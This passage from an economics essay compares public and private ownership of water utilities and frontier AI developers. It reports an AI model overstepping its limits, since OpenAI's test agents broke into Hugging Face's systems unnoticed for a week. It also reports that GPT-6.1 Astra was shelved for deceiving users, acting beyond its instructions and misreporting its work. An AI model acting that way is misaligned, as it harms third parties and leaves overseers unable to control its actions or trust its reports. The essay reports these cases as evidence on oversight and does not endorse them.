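The water and energy studies in the previous section do not support the model's firmest prediction, that costs are always lower under private ownership. Utilities may have less room for cost-cutting than prisons, where wages make up about two thirds of costs. The public managers in these studies may also have had stronger incentives than the model allows for, especially where the utility was a separate company.

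In the model, quality can be higher under either public or private ownership. Porcher and Saussier (2017) used a large database of French municipalities and found significantly fewer leaks under private operators. This fits the prediction that private operators put more effort into improvements, but it could also be because their higher prices pay for better maintenance.

Leaks are a poor test of the theory, though, because a city can measure them. It can compare the water that enters the network with the water that customers receive, set a target and fine an operator that misses it. A private operator might fix the leaks that count towards its target and neglect things that nobody measures. Most research on the subject has the same weakness as a test, since quality that nobody can verify in court rarely appears in a database.

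Case studies of Paris and Berlin report that investment in the network was lower after the cities took full control. This is evidence against the view that public operators protect quality, but neither case is clear. Paris's network is compact and cheap to maintain. Berlin bought out its private shareholders in 2012 and 2013, just as the competition authority was forcing the utility to cut prices, so lower revenue may explain the drop. Investment is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a private operator that earns a return on everything it builds may build too much, while underinvestment by a public operator may cause no visible problems for years.

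The best evidence on health comes from privatization. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) used difference-in-differences to study Argentina, where about 30 percent of municipalities privatized their water services in the 1990s. It found that child mortality fell by about 8 percent in the areas that privatized, and by 26 percent in the poorest ones. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, which makes it less likely that the privatizing areas were getting healthier for other reasons.

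The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model can explain these large benefits, because much of the gain came from connecting more households and repairing neglected networks. Connections are easy to count, and the Buenos Aires concession set targets for them. A theory in which private companies simply sacrifice quality for profit could not explain the gains. The state company that previously ran the city's water had also been short of money for investment, so the comparison was with a weak public operator. Buenos Aires has since returned its water to public operation. The Argentine results do not show what happens when a city with nearly universal connections and a competent public operator privatizes its water.

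The councils of the cities in the previous section can get the outcomes they care about from a private company if they can measure them. Otherwise, they should worry about private cost-cutting. Public operation helps only if the operator has the money and motivation to do better. Public utilities also break written water-quality rules, which is a failure of enforcement rather than contracts.

### Safety work at AI companies

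Customers can easily judge much of an AI model's quality. A company that buys a coding assistant can see whether the code works, and can switch if a competitor's is better. Safety is harder to judge, and much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who never bought it.

Safety is also hard to specify in advance. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from deploying its more dangerous models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Experts could disagree for months about whether a model meets that standard. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The company therefore holds the residual control rights over what "sufficiently" means.

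More detail would help only so much. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of each major training run, similar to those that aviation and nuclear power use. It acknowledges that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior. An inspector can check that a company has written such an argument, much as the prison accreditors checked for written policies, but would need far more expertise to judge whether the argument is right.

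A developer that drops two weeks of safety testing saves some wages and releases its product sooner. If the product then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the damage could be many times greater than the saving, so θ would be well above 1. In that case public ownership is better, however weak its incentives are. But most cost-cutting at an AI company is very different. Engineers who find a way to run the same AI model on half as many chips save a lot of money without necessarily making it less safe. For that work θ is close to 0, and private ownership has the advantage.

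The argument about the armed forces also applies to frontier AI. A developer might train a dangerous model without breaking any law or contract, but a government that owned the developer could stop the training on suspicion alone.

That power is useful only if the government knows what is going on. The model assumes that the government can see the harm from each cut, even though it can't prove that harm to a court. At an AI company, even the owner may not see it. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). A ministry that owned the company would have had the right to intervene sooner, but it would have needed monitoring that OpenAI did not have.

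The case for private innovation also looks different in AI because the private manager in the model owns the company, while most researchers at a large AI developer are employees who need approval for their ideas, as they would in a public laboratory. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that a private manager who must share the gains with shareholders as well as the government may have less reason to innovate. Researchers' shares in the company restore some of that incentive, and a public operator would need another way to reward good ideas.

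Leading researchers are also hard to replace (their λ is close to 1), which in the model strengthens their incentives under public ownership. But this holds only if the government actually gives them half of what their ideas are worth, and civil service pay scales rarely allow that. If an irreplaceable researcher earns the same with or without a breakthrough, their incentives are those of someone with a λ of 0, apart from curiosity, reputation and a sense of duty.

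### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

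The simple model does not predict OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A private owner in that model ignores any harm the contract does not cover, so it would have released Astra and kept the revenue. OpenAI followed standards it had set for itself. In May, OpenAI (2026) had said that some of its internal safety practices went beyond what the law required.

One likely reason is that these particular faults would have hurt customers. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files wants to know what the agent did, and may cancel its subscription if the agent does more than it was asked or misreports its work. Competition and reputation then make the developer bear some of the harm. OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, the same month, so it had a new product to sell and gave up less by waiting.

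Suppose that the private owner in the worked example bears half of the harm from its cost-cutting, through lost customers, lawsuits or its own conscience. The private surplus then rises from 7 − 8θ to 7 − 8θ + 3θ². If the public manager is irreplaceable, public ownership now does better only when θ exceeds 1/2, up from 1/3. If the public manager has λ = 0.5, private ownership does better at every θ up to 1. The case for public ownership therefore depends a good deal on how much of the harm the company bears.

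The Hugging Face break-in shows what can happen when the harm falls on someone else. OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to detect an attack on another company's systems, and OpenAI showed restraint only after the attack. It paused new model training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its testing environments more thoroughly, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra slipped by some weeks, as Fortune reported.

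A company that holds back also loses more when its competitors keep going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August, a few days after its main rival, Anthropic, insisted that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could encourage or discourage restraint, since investors may value a reputation for safety but also dislike delays.

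A single shelved model is weak evidence about how AI companies usually behave, because cancelled launches get news coverage and quietly shortened tests don't. But the case does show that private owners can give weight to harms that no contract covers, so a government can't assume it would be more careful than the company it took over.

### Whether private companies innovate more

McGaughey (2025), in *Is public ownership or privatisation better?*, rejects the model's premise as "evidence-free". He describes it as the view that private contractors always cut costs and innovate more than public employees. He points out that much cutting-edge innovation happens in publicly funded universities, and includes the Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine among his examples.

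He is right that the model assumes a lot. Its managers work only for money, so it leaves out scientists who want to solve a problem or impress other scientists. A public manager in the model can at best match a private owner's effort to improve quality. The utility studies support him on costs. But Hart and colleagues are more careful than his summary suggests, since they conclude that private quality may be higher or lower than public quality.

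Private companies build the leading AI models, but they have also had far larger budgets for chips than universities and public laboratories. Their success could reflect better incentives or simply more money, and we cannot tell which from the AI record. It is therefore not a strong counterexample to McGaughey. A well-funded public developer would be a fairer test, but no government has run one at the frontier.

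McGaughey proposes a different test for public ownership, which is whether the property needed to start a business is "accessible", meaning that newcomers can get the land, capital, materials and skills to compete. If they can, he expects private ownership to work better, because competition will turn self-interest to public benefit. If a natural monopoly, a network or control of scarce skills keeps them out, he expects public ownership to do better. For AI, the question would be whether new developers can get enough chips, data and expertise.

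McGaughey compares wealthy countries, where he reports that about 90 percent of water is publicly owned, with lower bills and better outcomes than under private ownership. He finds similar patterns in electricity, rail and telecommunications. Such comparisons are much weaker evidence than the Catalan or Argentine studies, because countries differ in geography, wealth and the quality of their governments. The comparison would be fairer if the departures from public ownership were random, as McGaughey describes them, but that is hard to accept for England and Wales, where a government committed to privatization sold water along with much else.

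### Regulation as an alternative to ownership

Shleifer, one of the model's creators, reached a conclusion much less favorable to public ownership. In *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), he argues that governments can meet many social goals through contracts and regulation, without owning anything. He also argues that competition, reputation and private non-profit organizations strengthen the case for private provision. Managers of a non-profit can't pay themselves the savings as dividends, so they have less reason to let quality fall. GPT-6.1 Astra fits his point about reputation fairly well.

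Whether regulation can protect quality that a contract cannot specify depends on how much it resembles a contract. Hart and colleagues treat a regulation as a contract with gaps, which a private company will exploit. McGaughey says that this misrepresents the law. One important difference is that a government usually needs a company's consent to change a contract, but a legislature can change a rule without it. Regulation therefore leaves the government with more residual control than a contract does. However, a new AI model can make a rule out of date in months, and legislatures often take years to update one.

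Even when a contract does specify quality, an agency must be willing to enforce it. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, run by a private company called ESMOR. The contract specified what kind of staff to hire, but ESMOR still hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the federal immigration agency did too little about it. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

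Outside inspection could make more of AI safety enforceable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. For now they are there at OpenAI's invitation. But if independent assessors can establish how carefully a developer tested a model, a regulator could require a given level of care. Safety would then be easier to verify, more like the bacteria count in a water sample than the wear on an aging pump.

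OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and for "government interventions that shift incentives". This is close to Shleifer's position, and it suggests that OpenAI does not expect reputation and competition alone to produce enough restraint.

A government could take only some of a company's residual control rights. It could claim the final say over whether a dangerous model is trained or released, where cutting corners would do the most harm, and let the developer decide how to make its models cheaper and more useful. It would still need people who could tell when a developer's safety case was wrong.

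## Accountability of public operators

A government that takes the final say over a service needs someone to check how it uses that authority. Supporters of public operation often promise more accountability, which can mean several things. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a council, a court or the voters. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A water or power operator meets this standard only if someone outside it can get the information, demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

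### City departments, city companies and concession holders

A city department's records usually fall under freedom-of-information law, and its spending goes through the council's budget. But if the water department's accounts are combined with the city's other accounts, councillors may struggle to see what water costs. A city-owned company has separate accounts, which make its costs easier to see, but it may keep contracts and board papers confidential. A private concession holder reports what the contract and the law require, and it knows far more about the pipes than the council does.

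The law can narrow these differences. French municipalities must publish standard figures on price and performance every year, whoever runs the service. Ville de Paris' *Rapport annuel 2024 sur le prix et la qualité du service public* (2025) states that the standard format is meant to allow comparison between local authorities.

Councillors can get explanations most easily from a department, because they can call in the person who runs it. With a city company, they normally go through the board. Some councillors may sit on that board, which makes them partly responsible for the decisions they are asking about. A concession holder's managers answer to shareholders first and owe the city only what the contract requires, so an awkward question can turn into a legal dispute.

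It is harder to say which operator faces the strongest threat of penalties. Voters can remove a mayor, and the mayor can dismiss a manager, but water is one of dozens of things a mayor handles and it decides few elections. A council can dismiss the board of a city company. It can also fine a concession holder, or give the contract to another company when it expires. Losing the contract is the harshest of these penalties, but a council may be able to impose it only once in 20 years, and French companies usually kept their contracts at renewal.

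On paper, public operators do well at providing information and explaining their decisions, but seem weaker on facing consequences. American environmental law offers a test, because it applies the same rules to public and private operators.

### Violations of American air and water law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often public and private facilities broke two federal laws and how regulators responded. For the Clean Air Act, it covered 3,102 power plants, 11 percent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 percent of them government-owned, from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 4,277 water utilities, 89 percent of them public, from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and together they served about 250 million.

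The comparisons adjust for state, year, earlier violations, the type of facility or water source, and the county's income and ethnic makeup. The table shows the effect of public ownership, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Estimated gap for public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any violation during the year | 0.14 (0.07) | 1 percentage point higher, or 9% of the average |
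| Air: high-priority violation | 0.25 (0.07) | 1 percentage point higher, or 20% of the average |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.02 more, or 14% of the average |
| Water: testing and reporting violations per year | 0.55 (0.11) | 0.18 more, or 29% of the average |
| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | −0.01 (0.10) | about 1% less likely |
| Air: fine after a violation | −0.30 (0.09) | about 20% less likely |
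| Water: formal action after a violation | −0.25 (0.19) | 3 percentage points less likely |

A high-priority violator is a facility that fails, often persistently, to meet a core obligation, usually a pollution limit. A water utility commits a health violation when its water contains too much of a contaminant or when it fails to treat the water properly. It commits a testing or reporting violation when it takes too few samples, submits results late or does not tell customers about a problem.

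The gaps in water are small in absolute terms. A public utility would have one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra testing violation every five or six years. In relative terms, the gaps are larger than the percentages in the table suggest, because Konisky and Teodoro calculate the gap for a typical utility, which has very few violations, but divide it by the average for all utilities, which the worst ones push up. The same coefficients imply that a public utility has about 60 percent more health violations and 70 percent more testing violations than an otherwise identical private one.

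The evidence on punishment is weaker. Of the three results, only the one on fines is statistically significant. Regulators were about as likely to take some kind of action against a public power plant or hospital as against a private one, but less likely to fine it. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result counts even though it is not statistically significant, because their data cover nearly every utility of that size. That argument is weak, since they also say they use statistical significance to tell real patterns from chance.

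### Why fines work less well on public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing what a manager loses by obeying a rule and by breaking it. A new filter costs public and private utilities the same. A private utility can use an established legal procedure to ask its price regulator to let it pass the cost on to customers. The manager of a public utility has to persuade elected officials to raise bills, and the officials may prefer to wait until after the next election.

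A public body also risks less by breaking the rule. A fine on a city utility falls on the residents whom the law is supposed to protect, so regulators hesitate to impose one. They can't credibly threaten closure either. As Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the US Navy out of business. This difference between public and private operators is smaller for water, because a regulator can't shut down a private water monopoly either, though it could push for a different owner.

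Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental law while building the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court battles, then got a legislative exemption. Konisky and Teodoro quote the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

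The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how much raising a water bill hurts officials politically. The study also compares different facilities instead of following the same ones through a change of owner, so the gap may reflect public utilities having older pipes or drawing from dirtier rivers. Konisky and Teodoro's only measure of age was whether a utility first appeared in the federal database after 1981. When they widened the air comparison to every type of facility, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

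### Other studies of ownership and violations

In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) studied every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership made little difference overall. Among small systems, private ones had fewer contaminant violations but more testing and reporting violations. Among large systems, the pattern was reversed. Konisky and Teodoro say these results are broadly consistent with their own. That is true for testing by larger utilities, but the two studies' results on contaminants are opposite.

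Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used a much larger sample of about 318,000 water systems between 1988 and 2017. Public systems had more contaminant and treatment violations than private ones, but fewer testing and reporting violations. Many of the systems belonged to cafés, gas stations and factories with their own supply, but the results held for community systems alone. Most of the systems are small, which may be why the testing result differs from Konisky and Teodoro's.

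Testing violations can hide contamination violations, because contamination goes unrecorded when an operator skips the test. Fu and colleagues found that many private systems had failed to submit a required sample. The researchers suspect that some private operators accept a cheap testing violation to avoid discovering an expensive contamination problem, so they do not conclude that public water is less safe.

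Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, avoids some of these problems by following systems through a sale. Her working paper covers 49 municipal systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022. She used difference-in-differences to compare them with similar systems that stayed municipal. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4 a year relative to the comparison group, and testing and reporting violations accounted for 1.1 of that drop. Health violations fell by 0.12, but that result disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

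She also collected the laboratory results, which can show a change in the water even when no limit is broken. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 percent, and an index of only those that immediately threaten health fell by 30 percent. Skipped tests probably don't explain these declines, because the new owners committed fewer testing violations.

This is the best evidence of the group, but it concerns small towns. The systems that companies bought served about 4,300 people on average, and the buyers could bring in specialists that such a town can't afford. Neighboring towns might get some of the same benefit by merging their utilities. A sale also added a regulator, since state commissions set the prices of all the privatized systems, while municipal systems often need no such approval. Customers may have paid for the improvement through higher prices. In Pennsylvania in 2020, private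 systems charged an average of $62.62 for 4,000 gallons a month and municipal ones charged $35.77, although these figures don't follow the same systems over time.

A study of sewage and other wastewater contradicts Konisky and Teodoro on punishment. Earnhart and Jacobson followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. According to the Institute for Policy & Social Research's summary of their work, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, enforcement reduced later violations at government facilities and had no measurable effect at private ones. This may be because public managers mind the embarrassment of a penalty more than its cost. Municipal sewage plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities, but regulators also took action against them more often.

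Errors in the federal drinking water database affect most of this research. *Private Water Utilities*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the database's ownership data are inaccurate and that the EPA does not verify them. If the errors are random, they will tend to make differences between public and private systems harder to detect. Sorensen Montoya took her sales data from state commission files, so she relies less on the federal ownership data.

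None of these studies suggests that public ownership by itself makes an operator more likely to obey the law, and several lean toward the opposite conclusion. Wallsten and Kosec found a more consistent pattern for what they call benchmark competition. Violations of both kinds were less common in counties where customers were divided among many water systems. They think consumers and regulators put more pressure on a utility when they can compare it with others nearby. Counties with many utilities may differ in other ways, but if their explanation is right, published figures like the French ones can make up for some of the missing competition.

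### Citizen oversight in Paris, Grenoble, Terrassa and Lyon

Some cities that returned their water service to public operation also gave residents a formal role in overseeing it. Paris set up a water observatory in 2006, four years before Eau de Paris took over distribution. *Observatoire parisien de l'eau* (Coing, 2014) describes it as a tool for consultation and citizen control. Its members include councillors, users, water institutions and researchers, and anyone else interested may take part. The city informs the observatory of every important decision on water management, and the observatory can give an opinion before the council votes.

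The observatory also has a vote on the board of Eau de Paris. Representatives of staff, consumers and environmental groups also sit on the board, according to the Commission nationale du débat public (2023), the French commission that organizes public debates. This gives people outside the town hall early information and a chance to demand explanations, but they can't impose much because the council still decides.

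Coing reports that Parisians have used the observatory to debate the price of water, flood risk, whether the first cubic meters should be free, and the renewal of the contract that sets Eau de Paris's targets. Decisions that the observatory changed are harder to find. It had its vote on the board for at least part of the time that the city was overcharging Eau de Paris. The regional auditors at CRC Île-de-France had the time, training and legal access to work through the accounts, and they published the official reply with their findings.

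Grenoble took its water service back into public hands at the start of the 2000s, after a bribery case, and gave people from outside the council a third of the seats on the new operator's board. A users' committee advises on matters such as prices and investment, but the board seats carry more weight. Campaigners have held seats on the city region's later operating board. One told a parliamentary inquiry that he spoke for a group that had been active on local water issues for about 30 years (Assemblée nationale, 2021). He had been the elected official in charge of sanitation from 1995 to 2008. Someone with that background knows which questions to ask, but he may have to judge decisions he helped to make.

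Terrassa created a citizen water observatory after taking over its water service in 2018. Residents' groups, unions, businesses, researchers and political parties use it to study the service and propose policies, but their opinions do not bind the council. The observatory therefore could not have blocked the city's steep increase in water prices in 2024.

Greater Lyon went a little further when it returned to public water operation in 2023. Its users' assembly elects four members to the operator's board, according to Sciences Po Lyon's *Fonctionnement de l'Assemblée des usagers de l'eau* (2026), which calls electoral renewal a pivotal moment for the arrangement. A council can weaken most such bodies as easily as it created them. Most accounts of these bodies come from participants or sympathizers, and describe how the bodies work without testing whether they changed prices or service.

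### Public ownership without local control in Flint

Flint, Michigan, owned its water utility throughout one of the worst American water scandals of recent decades. In 2011, when the city was close to insolvency, the governor put an emergency manager in charge, with powers that normally belonged to the mayor and council. In April 2014, under a later emergency manager, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing water from the Flint River, which was cheaper. The treatment plant did not add the chemicals that stop pipes from corroding, and lead from old pipes got into the water. Fu and colleagues attribute the crisis to improper treatment and failures at several levels of government.

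Residents complained almost at once about the water's color and smell. In March 2015 the city council voted to go back to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager refused. Flint switched back only in October, after outside researchers had found high lead levels in homes' tap water and a local pediatrician had found them in children's blood.

The information existed and residents demanded explanations, but they could not impose consequences because the person in charge answered to the governor, not to them. An elected council might well have chosen the river too, to save money, but it would have been able to reverse the decision in March.

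The state was also responsible for enforcing drinking water law in Flint. Its environmental agency would have had to overrule a manager the governor had appointed, and it instead spent months insisting that the water was safe. Most of the compensation came from the state budget, so Michigan's taxpayers paid for officials' mistakes. Courts dismissed criminal charges against several of those officials on procedural grounds.

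### A state that both runs and polices a frontier model

A government that ran a frontier model while licensing private ones would face a similar conflict. If the public developer skipped a required safety test, the regulator could fine it, but the money would only move from one public budget to another. If the regulator withdrew the developer's permission, it would halt a program that ministers had championed and the armed forces might rely on. Like the Tennessee Valley Authority, the developer could ask the legislature for an exemption.

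The conflict could be sharper for public AI than for most American water systems. There, a city usually runs the utility and a state or federal agency enforces the law, so the two answer to different politicians. A national AI developer and regulator might both answer to the same head of government, as the manager and the environmental agency did in Flint. A regulator whose director the government can't easily dismiss would help, as would auditors who report to the legislature and know how to examine a model.

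A public developer may heed its regulator. Earnhart and Jacobson's wastewater results suggest that public managers can respond to penalties more than private ones do. Regulators could also require public and private developers to publish the same measures, such as how often their models give dangerous help or exceed their instructions, so that people could see whether the government's model was doing worse.

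Secrecy makes public operators harder to hold accountable. Anyone can fill a bottle at the tap and send it to a laboratory, which is how outsiders exposed the lead in Flint. Users can test a public chatbot in much the same way. But if a military or intelligence agency uses a model, the government may classify the test results, the accidents and even the purpose of the system. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to make a model help with a weapon would be useful to people trying to build one.

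Governments usually oversee classified programs through inspectors and legislators with security clearances. They can get information and demand explanations, but they can't tell voters much about what they find, so any consequences depend on this small group. American nuclear weapons plants are a discouraging precedent. The federal government owned them, contractors ran most of them, and secrecy kept outside environmental regulators away for decades. Konisky and Teodoro describe the cleanup needed after past government activities as immense.

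### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggests what a government may want from a frontier model. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

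In September the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

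The government's refusal does not prove that it planned either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. Armed forces have reason to object to any supplier that keeps a veto, particularly over something as changeable as an AI model. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove the politicians who decide how to use force but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

Each side wanted the residual control rights over how the Pentagon used Claude. If the government had owned Anthropic, it would already have held those rights, and an official could have settled the matter with an internal order. Engineers might have objected, resigned or leaked. Because the developer was instead a separate company with money for lawyers, all three parts of accountability were present, at least for a while: the disagreement became public, the government had to justify itself to judges, and one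 court ruled against it.

The government could still punish Anthropic as a large customer, however, even though the company is privately owned. Other developers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. Anthropic's protection came from the courts as much as from private ownership, and so far the courts have disagreed with each other.

### Government power over information

The dispute bears on the broader objection that public operation of AI would concentrate power over information. A city that runs the water supply gains no influence over what its residents read or believe, but people ask AI models about elections, history, medicine and their legal rights. A government that ran a popular model could change the model's answers to millions of such questions by adjusting its training or instructions, and few users would notice. The government could also keep records of what users asked.

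Governments have police, tax inspectors and courts, so the same records are more dangerous in their hands than in a company's. Surveillance has also needed a lot of staff until now, some of whom refuse orders or talk to journalists. A model that can read everyone's messages removes much of the need for those staff.

People usually reply, correctly, that a few unelected private companies already have this influence over information. A government can also put pressure on those companies without owning them. But it would find several companies with different owners harder to control than one ministry, and a user who distrusts one model can try another.

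Public broadcasting suggests that independence from the government of the day is possible but fragile. The BBC has often criticized the governments that set its funding, while Hungary's public broadcaster came to promote Viktor Orbán's government. A public AI service would need protection from political control, including a board that ministers can't replace at will, published instructions for the model and strict limits on who can see users' conversations.

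The objection applies most strongly to a government that takes over the leading developers or bans private competitors. A public option leaves people free to use something else, which limits the harm from slanted answers. That freedom protects them much less from surveillance, because switching chatbots doesn't stop a government from using its own model to read their messages.

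## Capture by companies, politicians and suppliers

Capture occurs when a public body runs or regulates a service to benefit a group that it is meant to supervise or serve impartially. This differs from a government misusing a public service for its own ends.

Scholars disagree about how much "capture" should cover. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), counts any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include most successful lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence is the cause.

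Under this narrower definition, lobbying is only an attempt at influence, which may fail or even improve a rule. Bribery is one means of capture, but a company can also capture an agency legally, for instance by being its only source of information. An official's agreement with a company is weak evidence of capture, because the official may agree on the merits. The public interest is also hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, so an accusation of capture is often partly a disagreement about policy.

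A private company that runs a utility can influence the council or regulator that supervises it. Politicians can make a public operator favour their supporters, including through patronage, the use of jobs, contracts or low prices as political rewards. Suppliers can influence a public operator that depends on them for equipment or advice.

### The Grenoble water concession

Grenoble ran its own water service for more than a century until 1989, when its mayor, Alain Carignon, handed it to a private company, COGESE, on a 25-year contract. Lyonnaise des Eaux, which later became part of the water group Suez, owned most of COGESE. Courts established that a Suez subsidiary had paid Carignon $3 million in bribes and contributed illegally to his election campaign. He also received 121 free plane tickets and the use of a Paris apartment. A court convicted him in 1995, and he served 29 months in prison,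 according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization.

COGESE had to pay the city about $35 million in entry fees, in annual installments, and raised customers' water charges to recover the money. The contract also let it raise the price whenever the city used less than 12.8 million cubic meters a year, and water use was already falling. COGESE bought accounting, insurance and other services from its parent company, Suez, at inflated prices, which moved money to Suez under the guise of ordinary expenses. Regional auditors estimated that the full contract would have cost residents an extra $145 million.

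The council could check very little of this. Raymond Avrillier, an opposition councillor who helped to expose the scandal, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that only the mayor and the company had signed the contract and that other councillors had no access to it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2021). By 1995 the city had nobody left on its staff to supervise the company. It struggled to find an independent consultancy because most had ties to the big water groups. The one it found calculated that the concession's rate of return was ten percentage points higher than the contract stated.

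The courts eventually confirmed the corruption, but not every detail of the account given by Avrillier, a campaigner who later helped to run the public service. He first complained in 1989, and France's highest administrative court did not annul the council's decision to privatize until 1997. The city took the service back fully in 2000.

Prices stopped rising five years before the return to public operation. Avrillier's figures in *A Return to the Source* show that they rose 102 percent between 1988 and 1995, then did not increase until 2004. By 1995 the scandal was public and a new council was in office, so exposure and renegotiation seem to have ended the steep increases. Avrillier credits public operation with at least tripling maintenance, which matters more in the long run, but he gives no independent confirmation.

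### Berlin's secret contracts

In 1999 Berlin sold just under half of its water utility to private investors for about €1.7 billion. The sale contracts were secret, but no bribery was proven. The price formula allowed a return on the utility's capital equal to the average yield on ten-year government bonds over 20 years, plus 2 percentage points. Berlin's constitutional court struck down the extra 2 points in October 1999, but the city had promised to compensate the investors if that happened. Water prices stayed level until the end of 2003 and then rose sharply.

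Investors pay more for a safe income, so the city presumably got a higher sale price by guaranteeing their return. Such a guarantee isn't necessarily capture, but these investors were to earn more than bondholders while taking little more risk. Berliners couldn't judge the deal because the contracts were secret until a newspaper published them in 2010. In February 2011, 98 percent of those who voted in a referendum backed a law requiring full disclosure.

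The politicians gained as well as the companies. They got the sale money at once, and water customers paid for it over the following years. The city kept a majority stake and shared in the profits, so it had little reason to approve lower tariffs when they came before one of its own departments. The federal competition authority, which had no share in the profits, eventually forced prices down.

### AGBAR's position in Catalonia

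AGBAR, a water company controlled by Veolia, supplies almost 90 percent of the people in Catalonia who get their water from private operators. This alone is not evidence of capture, because a company can win a large market share by being good at its job. Bel and Bühler are more concerned with what happens when a council wants to leave.

A Spanish council that ends a contract early has to justify the decision by the efficiency of the service as well as by savings. Even after a contract expires, the council has to show that public operation complies with national budget law. The company can challenge each step in court, which delays the takeover and makes it more expensive even if the council wins.

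Litigation is a much bigger problem for a small town than for the company. In the larger Catalan towns, a takeover saved a household about €5 a year. In a town of 2,000 households, the same saving would total roughly €10,000 a year, which doesn't pay for much litigation. A company with hundreds of contracts can also gain from a reputation for suing, since the next council considering a takeover will have heard about it.

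Companies are entitled to defend their contracts in court, but it is closer to capture when a council keeps an operator it considers worse because it can't afford the lawsuit. It is unclear how often this happens. AGBAR's hold is not complete, since Catalonia has an unusually high rate of public takeovers. Bel and Bühler think this is largely due to resistance to the dominant company. Smaller towns have also begun to cooperate on takeovers so they can resist AGBAR's legal threats.

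### Prices, jobs and elections

Politicians can hold down a public operator's prices before an election and put off work on the pipes, as Konisky and Teodoro suspected American officials of doing. The political scientists Brian Min and Miriam Golden found a more direct sign of this in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Over four decades, the share of electricity that the government-owned power company supplied but never billed rose just before state elections. But power theft was common there, so this is weak evidence about a German or French city with meters in every building.

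Politicians sometimes push prices up instead. Paris did this by charging its water operator excessive fees, which few voters would have noticed on their bills.

Patronage through unnecessary jobs or inflated pay should lower productivity. The German utilities Stiel studied did not become less productive as governments gained control over them, which suggests that patronage was not a serious problem there, or at least that it did not grow with public control. The American survey of local governments found no link between unionization and bringing services back in-house. Hart and colleagues cite earlier American research that found strong public-sector unions made local governments less likely to privatize. Both results can be true if unions are better at preventing privatization than at reversing it.

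Patronage doesn't always make the service worse. Hart and colleagues point out that extra staff can produce better service than is worth paying for, and suggest some European state airlines as examples. A customer satisfaction survey could therefore miss patronage.

### Why bribery and patronage have opposite effects

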